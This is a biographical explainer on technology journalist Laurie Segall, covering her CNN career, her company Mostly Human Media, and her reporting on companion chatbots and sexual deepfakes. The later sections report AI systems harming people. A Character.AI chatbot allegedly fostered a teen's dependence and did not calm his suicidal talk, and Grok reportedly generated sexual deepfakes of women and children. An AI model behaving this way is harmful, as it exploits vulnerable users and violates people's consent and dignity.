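# Laurie Segall: from CNN technology correspondent to founder of Mostly Human Media

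## How did Laurie Segall become CNN's senior technology correspondent?

Laurie Segall is an American journalist who covers technology and its effects on the people who use it. She worked at CNN for about a decade, finishing as its senior technology correspondent, and left in 2019 to co-found a company that she now runs as Mostly Human Media. She also hosts its weekly podcast, *Mostly Human*. Much of her recent reporting concerns two uses of artificial intelligence (AI), companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Companion chatbots are AI programs that act as a friend, partner or fictional character in continuing conversation. Sexual deepfakes are sexually explicit images or videos of real people, made with AI without their consent. Segall began her career on a much more cheerful subject, young technology companies and their founders.

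### From the newsroom to a startup beat

The story of Segall's early years comes mostly from her own interviews and her 2022 memoir, *Special Characters*. She graduated from the University of Michigan in 2008 with a degree in political science. In The M Dash's *CNN'S Laurie Segall on Misfits, Underdogs, and Getting in the Door* (2018), she recalled that as a student she found the contact details of the woman who ran CNN's internships and kept calling her. CNN rejected her for one internship before giving her another.

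After graduating, Segall got a junior job in the newsroom. She told Her Agenda, a careers site for women, that she attached microphones to guests and rolled the teleprompter for anchors.

Sources disagree about when Segall joined CNN. CNN gave her starting year as 2010 in an older biography, which survives in TVmaze's *Laurie Segall*. In *Special Characters*, a review of her memoir, Freedenberg (2022) writes that she arrived in 2008, fresh out of college. The earlier date is much better supported, partly by a story from the memoir. According to another review, Porchlight Books' *Special Characters* (2022), Segall went early to Bernie Madoff's fraud case to hold a courtroom seat for a more senior journalist. She noticed that she could hear the proceedings from a pay phone outside, and used it to call in the outcome so that CNN had it first. Madoff pleaded guilty in March 2009 and was sentenced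 that June, so she must have joined before 2010. Perhaps she began reporting for CNNMoney, the network's business site, in 2010.

Segall's first full-time job was in a unit named Business Updates, where she had to learn finance from scratch. She was not fond of the unit, and called it "the bad wedding table" when she spoke to theSkimm, a newsletter and podcast company. But the job kept her at CNN and left her time for other things. Apple had just opened the iPhone's app store, the country was in recession, and smart people her age were starting companies instead of going to Wall Street. Segall told Her Agenda that she had never been "a gadget girl". In 2008 and 2009 she was drawn instead to the founders, whom she thought of as fellow misfits, and she spent her free time getting to know them.

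She then turned the hobby into a job without waiting to be asked. She told the coaching company Reboot (2022) that she had paid her own way to South by Southwest, the Austin festival where many startups showed off new apps, and passed herself off as a producer while she was still a production assistant. She persuaded founders such as Dennis Crowley of Foursquare, a location-sharing app, to go on camera, then persuaded her bosses to use the footage. By 2010, Freedenberg writes, Segall was interviewing Jack Dorsey of Twitter.

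A female mentor told Segall that she was already doing the work of a startup reporter and should ask for the title. Segall wrote a description of the job, which did not exist at CNN, and gave it to an executive. She has described this person as the executive editor in one account and the head of CNN Money in another, though they may have been the same person. CNN eventually created the post. The details come from Segall herself, but she has told the story in much the same way several times, and by 2012 she was covering Facebook's $1 billion purchase of the photo app Instagram as a startup reporter.

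Segall's main work in these years was interviewing founders before most viewers had heard of them. They included the creators of Instagram and Uber, and Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who then ran a location-sharing app named Loopt. The interviews were largely about who these people were and what they were trying to build. They earned her recognition in her field, including a place on Forbes' "30 Under 30" list, and gave her sources who later became very powerful.

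Segall relied on personal relationships with founders and investors, so she had a lot to lose by embarrassing one of them. Early on, an investor sent her inappropriate text messages. She told The M Dash that she kept quiet because he might spread rumors about her, or other men in the industry might become wary of talking to her. By 2018 she was saying that she wanted to be a misbehaving investor's "worst nightmare".

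Segall also used her knowledge of social media on stories unrelated to startups. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, she reconstructed the deleted Instagram account of one of the suspects. Weeks later, while reporters camped outside the home of Ariel Castro's daughter, Segall reached her through Facebook and got the interview. Castro had held three women captive in Cleveland for a decade. CNN listed both stories in the biography at TVmaze, which gives Segall's title as "technology correspondent". She was therefore promoted to senior correspondent after the spring of 2013, and she had the title by March 2017.

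### Turning to the users

The same biography lists a series on sex trafficking in Silicon Valley and how traffickers recruited victims through social networks, so Segall was covering the harms of technology fairly early. These harms became her main focus with *Revenge Porn: The War on Women* (2015), an online series that she wrote, hosted and executive produced.

Sexual images posted without the consent of the person in them are usually called revenge porn. The people who post them often add the victim's name and links to her social media profiles, which strangers use to find and harass her, as Campbell Law Observer's *The Criminalization of Revenge Porn* explains. By July 2015, only 24 American states had criminal laws against it. Segall says she had to go around executives who told her no before CNN would cover the subject. In 2016, the series won a Gracie Award, a prize for media by and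 about women, for best original online programming.

Segall's reporting on revenge porn was the clearest break from her founder interviews at CNN. In those interviews she asked how people had built a product, but here she focused on people who might never have chosen to use it. The reporting also gave her a specialism that she kept after leaving CNN. In 2025, when the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, PBS News Hour interviewed her for *What to know about the new federal law against revenge porn*.

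Segall next pitched a show of her own to Jeff Zucker, CNN's president, with a PowerPoint presentation. She argued that technology now underlay love, death, politics and money, and that CNN should cover it that way. Zucker agreed, and *Mostly Human with Laurie Segall*, a documentary series of six half-hour episodes, appeared on March 12, 2017. It was the first original series for CNNgo, CNN's streaming service, which had previously been available only to cable and satellite television subscribers. VideoNuze's *CNN Pivots Strategy on CNNgo to Add Free Original Programming (EXCLUSIVE)*, a copy of a Variety report, says CNN made the series free to everyone and likens it to a real-life version of the dystopian television drama *Black Mirror*.

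One episode of the series dealt with the 2015 data breach at Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and another with a hacker who had become the Islamic State's star on Twitter. In an episode about depression among entrepreneurs, Jerry Colonna, who coaches startup founders, began questioning Segall instead, and she started to cry. Her boss advised her to cut the scene because it made her look bad. She kept it, and told Reboot that the series was the first time she had felt like herself on camera.

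Two of the six episodes relate directly to her later work. "Dead, IRL" was about a chatbot modeled on a real person. In the accompanying CNNMoney article, also titled *Dead, IRL*, Segall writes that Eugenia Kuyda, who ran an AI startup, lost her best friend, Roman, in November 2015. Kuyda and a developer on her team used his text messages, tweets and Facebook posts to build a chatbot that wrote in his style. Friends texted it to thank him and tell him they missed him, and many of them found it comforting. Segall had several long conversations with it and found it unsettling in a way that rereading a dead friend's messages would not be, because somebody seemed to be replying.

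Segall then volunteered to have a similar bot made of herself. She gave Kuyda all her private conversations with her best friends, her mother and her boyfriend, along with her Twitter and Facebook accounts. A couple of weeks later she tried the bot. It sent quick texts much as she did and reflected her taste in music. It also made sexual remarks, brought up her fear of being alone and her trouble trusting people, and presented a line about the meaning of life from an old private joke as her view. Some of what it wrote was wrong. Segall decided not to release it. "I don't have any control over what it says," she wrote, and she could not imagine leaving it to her family.

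Segall's interest in chatbots that imitate real people dates back to at least March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The connection with companion chatbots is even closer, because Kuyda also created Replika, an app she was developing into a "virtual friend" for its users. More than two million people had downloaded it by the time The MIT Press Reader published *Chatting With the Dead*. The other relevant episode, "I Love You, Bot", featured a Frenchwoman engaged to a robot made from 3D-printed parts, as Stealth Optional's *French woman falls in love and gets engaged to a robot* recounts.

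"Dead, IRL" is mostly about grief and about who controls a person's words after death. Everyone in it knew whom the bot was imitating, and the people talking to it were adults who had sought it out. Calling the series a warning about companion chatbots as they later developed would therefore be an exaggeration. But Segall had already seen that a fairly crude program could provoke strong feelings in people who knew it was a program.

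### Zuckerberg and Facebook

The interview that brought her the most attention, also with a founder, came a year later. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm with ties to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of some 50 million Facebook users without their knowledge, a figure that later rose to as many as 87 million. Only about 300,000 people had taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but Facebook at the time let apps gather information about their users' friends as well. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said nothing in public for several days while the company's share price fell. On March 21 he gave Segall what CNN (2018) billed as his first on-camera interview since the scandal broke. He also spoke to The New York Times, so the CNN interview was exclusive only on television.

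Segall's opening question was "What happened? What went wrong?" The long excerpts in WPTV's *Mark Zuckerberg in his own words* show how much he conceded:

- He apologized for "a major breach of trust" and said that Facebook should not have relied on Cambridge Analytica's certification about the data.
- Failing to act sooner was probably the company's biggest mistake in the affair. It had been idealistic, and maybe naive, about letting people take their friends' data to other apps.
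- In 2016 Facebook had not been on top of Russian interference and fake news as it should have been, and he was sure that someone was trying to meddle in the 2018 midterm elections too.
- Asked why Facebook shouldn't be regulated, he replied, "I actually am not sure we shouldn't be regulated."

Zuckerberg defended Facebook's business model. When Segall asked whether it was on trial, he said that Facebook did not sell data to anyone, then described how its advertising worked. He said he would sue Cambridge Analytica only if an audit found that it still had the data, and that he would testify before Congress "if it's the right thing to do", which left him free to send somebody else. Still, WBUR's *Zuckerberg Appears Open To Some Government Regulation Of Facebook* (2018) treated his remark about regulation as the big headline of that round of interviews.

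The interview was well received. Mediaite's headline, *CNN's Laurie Segall Grills Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg in Rare TV Interview*, is a little strong, since the conversation also covered his advice to his 19-year-old self and how fatherhood had affected his outlook. Segall asked short, direct questions and mostly let him answer at length.

The interview may also have influenced Congress. Senator John Thune said in CNN's *Facebook at 15* (2019) that he and his colleagues considered Zuckerberg's answer to Segall about testifying, and then pursued his appearance "more aggressively". Zuckerberg testified on April 10. Thune was speaking in Segall's own documentary and said that they were already considering how to proceed, so the interview at most encouraged Congress to do something it was already considering.

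That documentary, *Facebook at 15: It's Complicated*, first aired on February 10, 2019. Segall had interviewed Zuckerberg again at Facebook's headquarters in October and November 2018. She used those interviews, and others with current and former staff, to follow the company from a Harvard dormitory to the Cambridge Analytica affair. She traces what came of each decision Zuckerberg made in the name of his stated mission, connecting the world. For example, the 2007 decision to let outside developers build apps on Facebook brought in money immediately and years later made the Cambridge Analytica data collection possible. She also covers Myanmar, where people used Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims and the company was slow to act on warnings.

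In the film's companion essay, which the New Orleans television station WGNO carried, Segall concluded, "A company that connected billions lacked a basic understanding of human beings." It's hard to imagine her writing that about a founder in 2010. Yet the film still relies largely on insiders. It interviews executives, early employees, senators and professional critics, and ordinary users appear mainly in old news footage. Zuckerberg's staff also supervised the October interview, sitting behind the cameras to take notes and keep time.

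CNN aired the film again later that month and turned the reporting into a four-part series for CNN 10 (2019), its short daily news program for students. Writing about her CNN work as a whole, Andy Hirschfield of The Observer credited her with hard-hitting interviews of the industry's biggest names and with telling the stories of average people who use their products. Talking Biz News reprinted the passage.

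*Facebook at 15* was her last big project for CNN before she left that year. She had been there since 2008, about eleven years, which most biographies round down to a decade. She was senior technology correspondent for at most six of those years, although she has said she held the title for a decade.

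## Why did she leave CNN, and how did her company become Mostly Human Media?

When Segall announced her own company in December 2019, she told Variety that she had left CNN to tell stories that a television network had little room for. Chowdhry (2019), in *Laurie Segall And Derek Dodge Launch A Content Studio Called Dot Dot Dot*, quotes her as saying that this kind of material "doesn't necessarily break down into soundbites". She said some of her ideas suited podcasts, and others suited documentaries, scripted shows or ordinary broadcasts. Swant, in the May 2026 Inc. article *Technology Is Outpacing the News Cycle*, gives much the same explanation, and adds that the timelines of traditional television were a problem as well as its formats.

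Segall very likely also wanted more control over her work. At CNN she had needed an executive's approval for each new kind of work, and a boss had advised her to cut the most personal scene from her six-part series about love, death and technology. The wish to work in other formats can't fully explain her departure, because CNN had already let her make that series and then a documentary about Facebook. There is no sign that she quarreled with the network, and Van Jones, a CNN host, was one of her company's first advisers.

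### Dot Dot Dot

Segall named the company Dot Dot Dot and founded it with Derek Dodge, who had been director of programming at Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central. Dodge told Variety that they wanted to build "a modern-day studio" that would make things for many platforms. He also wanted Dot Dot Dot to be a well-known brand with its own audience. The company has tried to be both, although a brand has to persuade people to come to it, while a studio can do well selling its work to other people's channels without viewers ever learning its name.

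The founders planned to start with audio and move into film and television later. Nicola Korzenko of PodFund, which invests in podcast companies, said this order was part of the reason PodFund invested. The order made sense because a podcast costs far less to make than a documentary and can show whether anyone is interested. The other investor Chowdhry names is LionTree, an investment bank for media and technology companies. Its advisory business, Kindred Media, was also going to support the studio. For the move into film, Segall and Dodge had the producer Michael Sugar as an adviser alongside Jones.

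Their distributor was iHeartMedia, the American radio company, which could promote a podcast on its own stations. That was probably worth as much to a new company with no audience as the investors' money.

### "First Contact"

The first product was *First Contact*, an interview podcast that Segall hosted. It was already running when she announced the company. One early episode covered the rise of dating bots, and another was a conversation about privacy with WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton.

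The show's publicity relied heavily on her contacts. iHeartPodcasts' listing, *First Contact with Laurie Segall*, says she had built "a decade's worth of trust and credibility in Silicon Valley" and could now take listeners behind the scenes. For her first project after leaving television, she talked to founders, as she had since her earliest days at CNN. The format was less ambitious than that of her television documentaries.

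The subjects were broader than that suggests, though. In 2020, as the episode list for *Mostly Human*, its successor, still shows, Segall covered:

- Facebook's plans for virtual reality, with Andrew Bosworth, the executive in charge of them
- the use of facial recognition by police, and its racial bias, in an episode about the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against it
- the lack of diversity in technology companies and on their boards
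- free speech online, at a time when Facebook faced an internal crisis and people were protesting over the police killing of George Floyd.

She also spoke to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt about HitRECORD, the creative website he started, and to the founder of TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service, about starting a business in a recession. The pandemic clearly prompted several episodes. In one, Phil Libin, a co-founder of the note-taking app Evernote, discussed how to make video calls less boring.

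Segall told the Observer that she wanted listeners to finish an episode "not sure how to feel about it" (Roush, 2019, *The strategy behind Dot Dot Dot Media*). She later promised her audience nearly the opposite.

The podcast had 35 episodes by October 6, 2020, according to its directory entry (iHeartPodcasts, *First Contact with Laurie Segall*, 2020). It seems to have stopped around then. In the feed, the Libin interview comes right before the trailer for Segall's next podcast, which she launched more than five years later.

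### Back to reporting, for CBS

One likely reason for the silence is that Segall had taken another job. In January 2020, less than two months after announcing Dot Dot Dot, she joined CBS News as a correspondent for *60 in 6*. The show was a version of *60 Minutes*, CBS's Sunday newsmagazine, for Quibi, a new streaming service that made short videos for mobile phones. She was still hosting *First Contact* for Dot Dot Dot, as Talking Biz News noted when CBS hired her.

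Quibi was an odd next step for Segall, who had just complained about soundbites. CBS planned a weekly program with episodes of about six minutes, according to Paramount Press Express (2020), the network's publicity site. Perhaps length had never really bothered her. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *CBS hires CNN tech reporter for Quibi*, she said she wanted to "ask questions that don't have easy answers" and was enthusiastic about working on an emerging platform. Bill Owens, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, said she gave the program "an instant advantage" on one of the most important subjects of the time.

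CBS had planned to start the program in April. It opened in June instead, with two episodes by another correspondent, Wesley Lowery, about Floyd's death in Minneapolis, according to Next TV's *Quibi to Debut ‘60 in 6’ June 14*. By then CBS was allowing up to ten minutes an episode.

Quibi shut down that December, and CBS moved Segall, Lowery and the other two correspondents, Enrique Acevedo and Seth Doane, to *60 Minutes+*, a new version of the program for its streaming service Paramount+. Primetimer noted that the segments would now be normal length. Across the two programs, Segall reported on online extremism and conspiracy theories, domestic violence during the pandemic, and the effects of COVID-19 on vulnerable people. She also appeared on the network's morning show. Much of this work was only loosely connected to technology, and it took her further from the industry than she had been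 since 2008.

Her later publicity often shortens all this to "a reporter for 60 Minutes", which overstates her role a little. The *60 Minutes* staff produced *60 in 6*, but Segall worked for the streaming versions, and people who read only the short biography would assume she appeared on the Sunday broadcast.

### A memoir and a bet on Web3

HarperCollins published Segall's memoir, *Special Characters: My Adventures with Tech's Titans and Misfits*, in March 2022. The book follows her and the technology industry through a decade. She starts as an outsider among outsiders, and as the others become extremely rich and powerful, she has to work out what her access to them is worth.

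In the notes for a course with Segall, Ladies Get Paid, a careers organization for women, lists sexism in media and technology, impostor syndrome, the value of mentors, and the depression that often goes with starting a company among the main themes. Segall presents the sexism as "death by a thousand cuts", an accumulation of small slights. She also shares gossip about Silicon Valley sex parties and a secret dungeon where a dominatrix locked up Apple engineers for "creative inspiration". The notes end with the future of AI and its ethics, several months before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject.

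Kevin Canfield, reviewing the memoir for the San Francisco Chronicle, called it "a candid account of tech's evolution in the 2010s" and a relatable portrait of an ambitious person at a crossroads in her career. The book is the fullest source on Segall's years at CNN, but it is not impartial, because she is describing people whose cooperation made her career.

Around the same time, Dot Dot Dot started D3, a network about Web3. Web3 is a loose name for online services that run on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Its supporters hoped it would let people own their data and digital property instead of leaving them with companies such as Facebook. That hope may explain why Web3 attracted Segall, who had just spent years reporting on Facebook's failures.

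Still, the company's publicity described D3's aim as "onboarding the mainstream" into Web3, which is closer to promotion than to journalism. Someone whose job is to bring people into a new technology is badly placed to tell them to stay out, and many people who bought cryptocurrencies around then lost a lot of money when prices collapsed in 2022.

Segall was still interested in Web3 in January 2023, when she discussed it at length in Entreprenista's *A Web3 Deep Dive with Laurie Segall* (2023), a podcast episode for women who run businesses. What happened to D3 after that is unclear. It doesn't appear in the company's recent descriptions of itself, and she most likely dropped it quietly as attention moved from blockchains to AI.

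### Three dates for one company

Segall and Dodge founded the company as Dot Dot Dot in 2019, although 2023 and 2026 can also look like the year it began.

Dot Dot Dot Media became Mostly Human Media in 2023, taking the title of Segall's 2017 series for CNN. The change probably came in the second half of the year. Segall still introduced herself as a co-founder of Dot Dot Dot Media in the January podcast, and her guest biography for Mountainfilm, a Colorado documentary festival, also uses the old name and seems to date from the May 2023 edition.

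In April 2026 Segall relaunched the company as a creator-led business, meaning one built around a person's own audience on podcasts and social platforms instead of around a network or newspaper. The company already existed, although Forbes called it her "new media company" and Swant also writes of a launch. Swant makes clear that it had evolved from Dot Dot Dot, and a year before the relaunch Mostly Human had won a Webby Award, a prize for online work, for a video titled *My Deepfake Relationship with Mark Zuckerberg*.

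Segall is more accurately called a co-founder, since Dodge was there from the start. In April 2026, the radio program behind The National Defense's *Talking AI with Laurie Segall* (2026) correctly introduced her as chief executive of a company she had co-founded in 2019. Many other biographies, including the one on Mostly Human Media's own link page, call her simply "founder".

Dodge has probably left the company, or at least has no public role. He featured prominently in the 2019 announcement, but in 2026 the company's publicity and the press coverage have been about Segall alone. This doesn't prove that he has sold his share, because a creator-led company would naturally promote its host.

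### How the company works and earns

The most regular part of the business is *Mostly Human*, a podcast that began on March 26, 2026 and comes out every Thursday. Segall makes it with iHeartPodcasts, part of the company that distributed *First Contact*. It uses the old show's feed, so people who are still subscribed to *First Contact* receive the new episodes automatically. This is also why the Apple Podcasts listing, iHeartPodcasts' *Mostly Human with Laurie Segall*, gives the show's active years as 2019 to 2026.

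The same listing includes an iHeartMedia copyright notice. Segall's company may be independent of television networks, but its main regular product depends a good deal on a radio company.

The new podcast, *Mostly Human*, is much more about AI than *First Contact* was. AI was the main subject of seven of its first eight episodes, compared with only one of the last eight episodes of *First Contact*, which was on facial recognition. Segall's first guest was Becky Kennedy, the clinical psychologist known as Dr. Becky, who talked about bringing up children alongside AI, and her second was Sam Altman. Later guests included the head of a company that makes an AI therapy app, and Andrew Yeung, an entrepreneur and friend of Segall's, who gave a beginner's guide to using AI at work. The one episode not mainly about AI was about Colossal, a company trying to bring back the woolly mammoth.

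She had also changed what she promised her audience. In 2019 she had wanted people to leave unsure how to feel. In the trailer for *Mostly Human*, she offers them "a sense of agency over fear" and a clearer view of how technology can work for them. This promise is friendlier, and probably better for people already worried about AI. But it's harder to keep in an investigation, where the honest conclusion may be that the listener can't do much.

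Besides the podcast, the company publishes on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram and makes separate projects with partners. Inc. called this approach "portable IP" (intellectual property), meaning that the company develops a story it can release on different platforms as a podcast, a set of short videos or a film. Segall described nearly the same plan in 2019, when she said her stories didn't fit into one box. The main difference is that she no longer waits for a broadcaster or streaming service to buy the story first.

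The best example is *Searching for Mr. Deepfakes*, her series about a website for sexual deepfakes, which came out on May 27, 2026. Mostly Human made it with Paris Hilton's company, 11:11 Media. The videos are one to five minutes long and total about 40 minutes, and the companies released them all at once on TikTok so that people could watch straight through. Brooker (2026), in *Former CNN journalist teams up with Paris Hilton to air documentary*, reports that people had told Segall the story belonged on CNN or a streaming service, but she reasoned that those who most needed to see it, including teenagers who might become victims, were on social media. She also thought a story about going down internet rabbit holes suited an app where viewers do the same.

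"We're viewing Paris Hilton as our streamer," Segall told Brooker. Segall estimated that Hilton had about 12 million followers on TikTok and 26 million on Instagram. The series ran on Hilton's TikTok account as well as the company's, and her audience mattered most. Hilton also had a personal reason to take part, as an early victim of people sharing sexual images without consent, and had gone to Washington to support a bill against deepfakes. Segall recommends that other newsrooms work with influential people too, but few subjects have a celebrity with such a large following and such a good reason to care.

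TikTok imposes its own formats. Segall said a script had only a couple of seconds to catch the viewer, and she worried about losing nuance and heart in such short pieces. At CNN she could argue with the person who wanted a cut, but on TikTok her team bleeped out the word "porn" and considered code names for other terms without knowing whether the platform would penalize the videos anyway.

In a statement that Tubefilter carried, Segall called the project "a blueprint for the future of journalism". It might be one for reaching people, but it offers little evidence about how to pay for reporting, which took three years in this case. The series earns a share of TikTok's revenue, all of which Segall said would go to an organization that helps victims of digital abuse. That is admirable, but it also means that the company's best-known project of 2026 was not a source of income, at least on TikTok.

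The money therefore has to come from elsewhere, presumably from podcast advertising and from partners or buyers for individual projects. Mostly Human Media does not publish its revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether it makes a profit or still relies on its investors. As of late 2026, Segall is still its chief executive and podcast host, and the TikTok series is its latest large project.

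## What has she reported about the harm AI does to people?

### Megan Garcia and Character.AI

In October 2024 Segall released an interview with Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and historical figures. His favorite chatbot played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), he believed he was in love with the character and confided suicidal thoughts to it, and it never tried to calm the situation.

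The interview came out the week Garcia sued the company. It ran on Segall's new show, *Dear Tomorrow*, and on *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer design of technology products. Aza Raskin, one of the Center's founders, also talked to Segall about the case. Segall had been following it for months. Garcia first contacted her lawyer, Meetali Jain, in May 2024, so Segall was probably working on the story that summer, before there was a public lawsuit.

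Segall and Raskin treated the death as a problem with the product and with how companies were releasing AI in general. According to the Center's summary of their conversation, social media had already left people addicted and distracted by competing for their attention, and generative AI would make this worse by exploiting loneliness and the need for intimacy. A companion chatbot can keep users engaged by expressing affection at any hour, without relying on other people's posts as a social network does, and lonely people are likely to stay longest. Segall and Raskin wanted guardrails before more children were harmed.

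This was a much darker version of what Segall had found in 2017, when friends of a dead man drew comfort from a chatbot that imitated him. Those users were adults grieving for someone they had really known. The two cases soon became more alike, when Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting several chatbots of her dead son, which anyone could talk to. Jain tried one and found its voice "eerily similar". Segall had once decided against releasing a bot of herself because she couldn't control what it would say, but Garcia's family had no choice about the bots of her son.

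Garcia's lawyers alleged that Character.AI had deliberately built an addictive product for children. One of them, Matthew Bergman, said Setzer would be alive if he had not been on the app, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. The company would not discuss the litigation, but on the day Garcia sued, it announced suicide prevention resources and guardrails for children. The changes included time limits for minors, according to Slashdot's *Teen Dies After Intense Bond with Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), and the head of trust and safety said the company took user safety "very seriously".

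A year later, Character.AI went much further and barred teenagers from open-ended chat, according to *Google, Character.AI Agree to Settle US Lawsuit Over Teen’s Suicide*. This supports Segall's view better than the first changes do, because a company probably wouldn't turn away some of its keenest users unless it thought the risk, or at least the legal risk, was serious.

In January 2026, before the case reached trial, Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Google was a defendant because the suit alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology while they worked there, according to Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son’s Death?* (2025). The broadcaster KION reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement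 or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. By July, Character.AI was telling the Bureau that it had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" with the families.

No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. He had been struggling with his mental health, and a lawsuit gives only one side's account. One death also can't show how often this happens. Jain estimates that around 250 people have contacted her organization since Garcia did, about harms they attribute to chatbots, from lost sleep to suicide. Because they chose to get in touch, the number is a poor guide to how common such harm is among users of these apps (Character.AI alone claimed 20 million in 2024), but the case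 Segall covered was clearly not an isolated one.

An online biography of Segall credits her segment with bringing international attention to chatbot addiction. An earlier version also called her the first reporter to cover the story, but the current one does not.

The New York Times probably deserves more of the credit for spreading the story, which would almost certainly have traveled around the world without Segall. Kevin Roose published a detailed report in the Times on October 23, 2024, which ISPR, a society of media researchers, abridged in *Can AI, and our robot stories, be blamed for a teen’s suicide?* (2024). Garcia was still only planning to sue when the report appeared, and Slashdot's readers were arguing about it the same morning. The Center released Segall's episode the next day. Garcia also spoke to CNN that week, and Roose played part of his own interview with her on his podcast,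 as Fortune reported. Segall may well have started work before Roose did, and she gave Garcia far more room to speak than a news report could. Two weeks later the Center returned to the lawsuit in *What Can We Do About Abusive Chatbots?* (2024), which took Segall's episode as its starting point.

### A deepfake of herself

Segall's other main subject, sexual deepfakes, has affected her personally. In 2023, technologists asked if they could have an AI attack her to see what it would come up with, and she agreed. She described the result in On with Kara Swisher's *Deepfake abuse panel, featuring Laurie Segall* (2026), a podcast discussion. The AI began with true facts, such as her interviews with Mark Zuckerberg. She hadn't known that the demonstration would end with sexually explicit deepfakes of her, shown to an audience. She felt ashamed and humiliated, as if people had really seen her naked,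 and she couldn't put a sentence together.

This demonstration was very likely the basis of *My Deepfake Relationship with Mark Zuckerberg*, her company's Webby-winning video about the future of disinformation. Webby winners traditionally get five words for a speech, and Segall's were "Deepfake World. Humanity Is Premium."

Segall's reaction to the deepfake demonstration is a good answer to the people who often told her that sexual deepfakes didn't matter because the images weren't real. The demonstration hurt her even though she had agreed to it and understood the technology. She pointed out that an 11-year-old girl would not have agreed to it or understood how it worked.

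Other women told her similar stories. One, a mother named Molly, said her husband's best friend had made deepfakes of about 80 women in their community. Afterward Molly would look at people on the bus and wonder whether they had seen hers. Another, in her early twenties, had considered suicide after people told her nothing could be done and blamed her for what had happened. Segall had heard much the same from victims when she covered revenge porn in 2015, though those women had usually known a picture existed.

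### The search for Mr. Deepfakes

In 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, someone told Segall about Mr. Deepfakes, then the largest website for sexual deepfakes. An anonymous owner had run it since 2018. Visitors could watch videos, upload their own, or pay another user to make one of a particular woman. They could also trade advice in the site's forums and buy a training manual. One user asked in the forums if it was wrong to want to make a deepfake of his sister-in-law. Segall thought the site was more dangerous for teaching people to make deepfakes than for the videos it hosted. She told Swisher that some users who made videos to order had probably earned more from the site than its owner had.

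By November 2023 the site held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, and users had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. These are the best independent figures, and they come from researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

Segall and her company usually describe the site's size with another number, 17 million a month at its peak, but accounts disagree about what it counts:

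- The podcast version of her investigation, Mostly Human's *Searching for Mr. Deepfakes* (2026), gives it as an estimate of monthly visitors.
- Swisher speaks of visits.
- Brooker writes that 17 million people used the site.
- Tubefilter's *Explicit deepfakes are a monumental problem* (2026) has 17 million views.

The safest reading of the figure is visits, since one person may visit a site many times in a month. It can't be views, because the researchers' total averages more than 20 million views a month since 2018, and the peak must have been higher. The figure is still rough, because other sources differ. Shortform's *Sextortion* (2025), a summary of an interview with Segall, gives 18 million monthly visitors, while Turner, in *Notorious Deepfake Porn Site Mr. Deepfakes Shuts Down for Good*, gives 13 million.

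Segall tells the story largely through women who are not famous. The main one is Joanne Chew, an artist and actor in Los Angeles with fewer than 3,000 followers, who searched for her name and found her face on hundreds of pornographic images and videos. Chew compares the experience to physical assault. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online abuse and joined Segall on Swisher's panel, thinks the two are different in kind but agrees the harm is serious.

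Chew was not a typical target. The researchers found that 95.3% of the people in the videos were celebrity women. They also documented hundreds of deepfakes of private individuals, which the site claimed to ban, but these were a small share of the total.

Segall mainly argued that what men were doing to actresses and politicians would soon happen in high schools, and she was right. In one survey that Swisher cited, one in eight American teenagers personally knew a victim. But the usual tool in schools now seems to be a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photo into a nude one, and it's unclear how much Mr. Deepfakes contributed to the spread of these apps. Goldberg puts more blame on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. By her count, it produced about 1.8 million deepfakes of women and children in nine days. She has an interest in that count because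 she is suing xAI, and images are much easier to make than videos. Still, the number is far larger than the 43,000 videos Mr. Deepfakes had gathered in more than five years.

To find the owner, Segall assembled a team of journalists and cybersecurity specialists, some of whom worked for free, and asked her followers for help. According to the Shortform summary, the crucial lead was a tip the team had at first overlooked, from Sidenty, a company that investigates people through public information. The team then compared the suspect's life with traces the owner had left online. For example, a red Mitsubishi mentioned in an old forum post helped lead them to his parents' house.

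*Reporter Spent Years Tracking Down the Man Behind a Deepfake Porn Website* (Griffith, 2026) describes the rest of the search. Facial recognition software found the man at a music festival and turned up a name on a wedding card. He had recently become a father, so the team called a local baby store, which had his home address from his registry. They called pharmacies until they found where he worked.

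This was clever, persistent reporting, and a bit uncomfortable. Segall used facial recognition on a private citizen, though in 2020 she had devoted a podcast episode to a campaign against police use of it. A stalker could also use the trick with the baby registry. The defense is that the man was hiding behind the kind of anonymity his site denied to others, and that the victims had no other way to reach him. Segall also called Goldberg for legal advice before going to the parents' home.

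She finally confronted him outside the Ontario hospital where he worked as a pharmacist. She had half hoped that, as a father, he would listen to an account of the harm the site was doing, but he walked inside without a word.

### Fourteen parts on a phone

The investigation became *Searching for Mr. Deepfakes*, a series of vertical TikTok videos that Segall made with Paris Hilton's company. In an interview published by The Fan Carpet, she called the project "kind of a beta test" for a new way of making documentaries.

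Reports differ on whether the series has 13, 14 or 16 parts. The number is almost certainly 14, which Hilton gave on her own TikTok account. Tubefilter counts 16, perhaps including trailers, but reproduces Hilton's caption in the same article.

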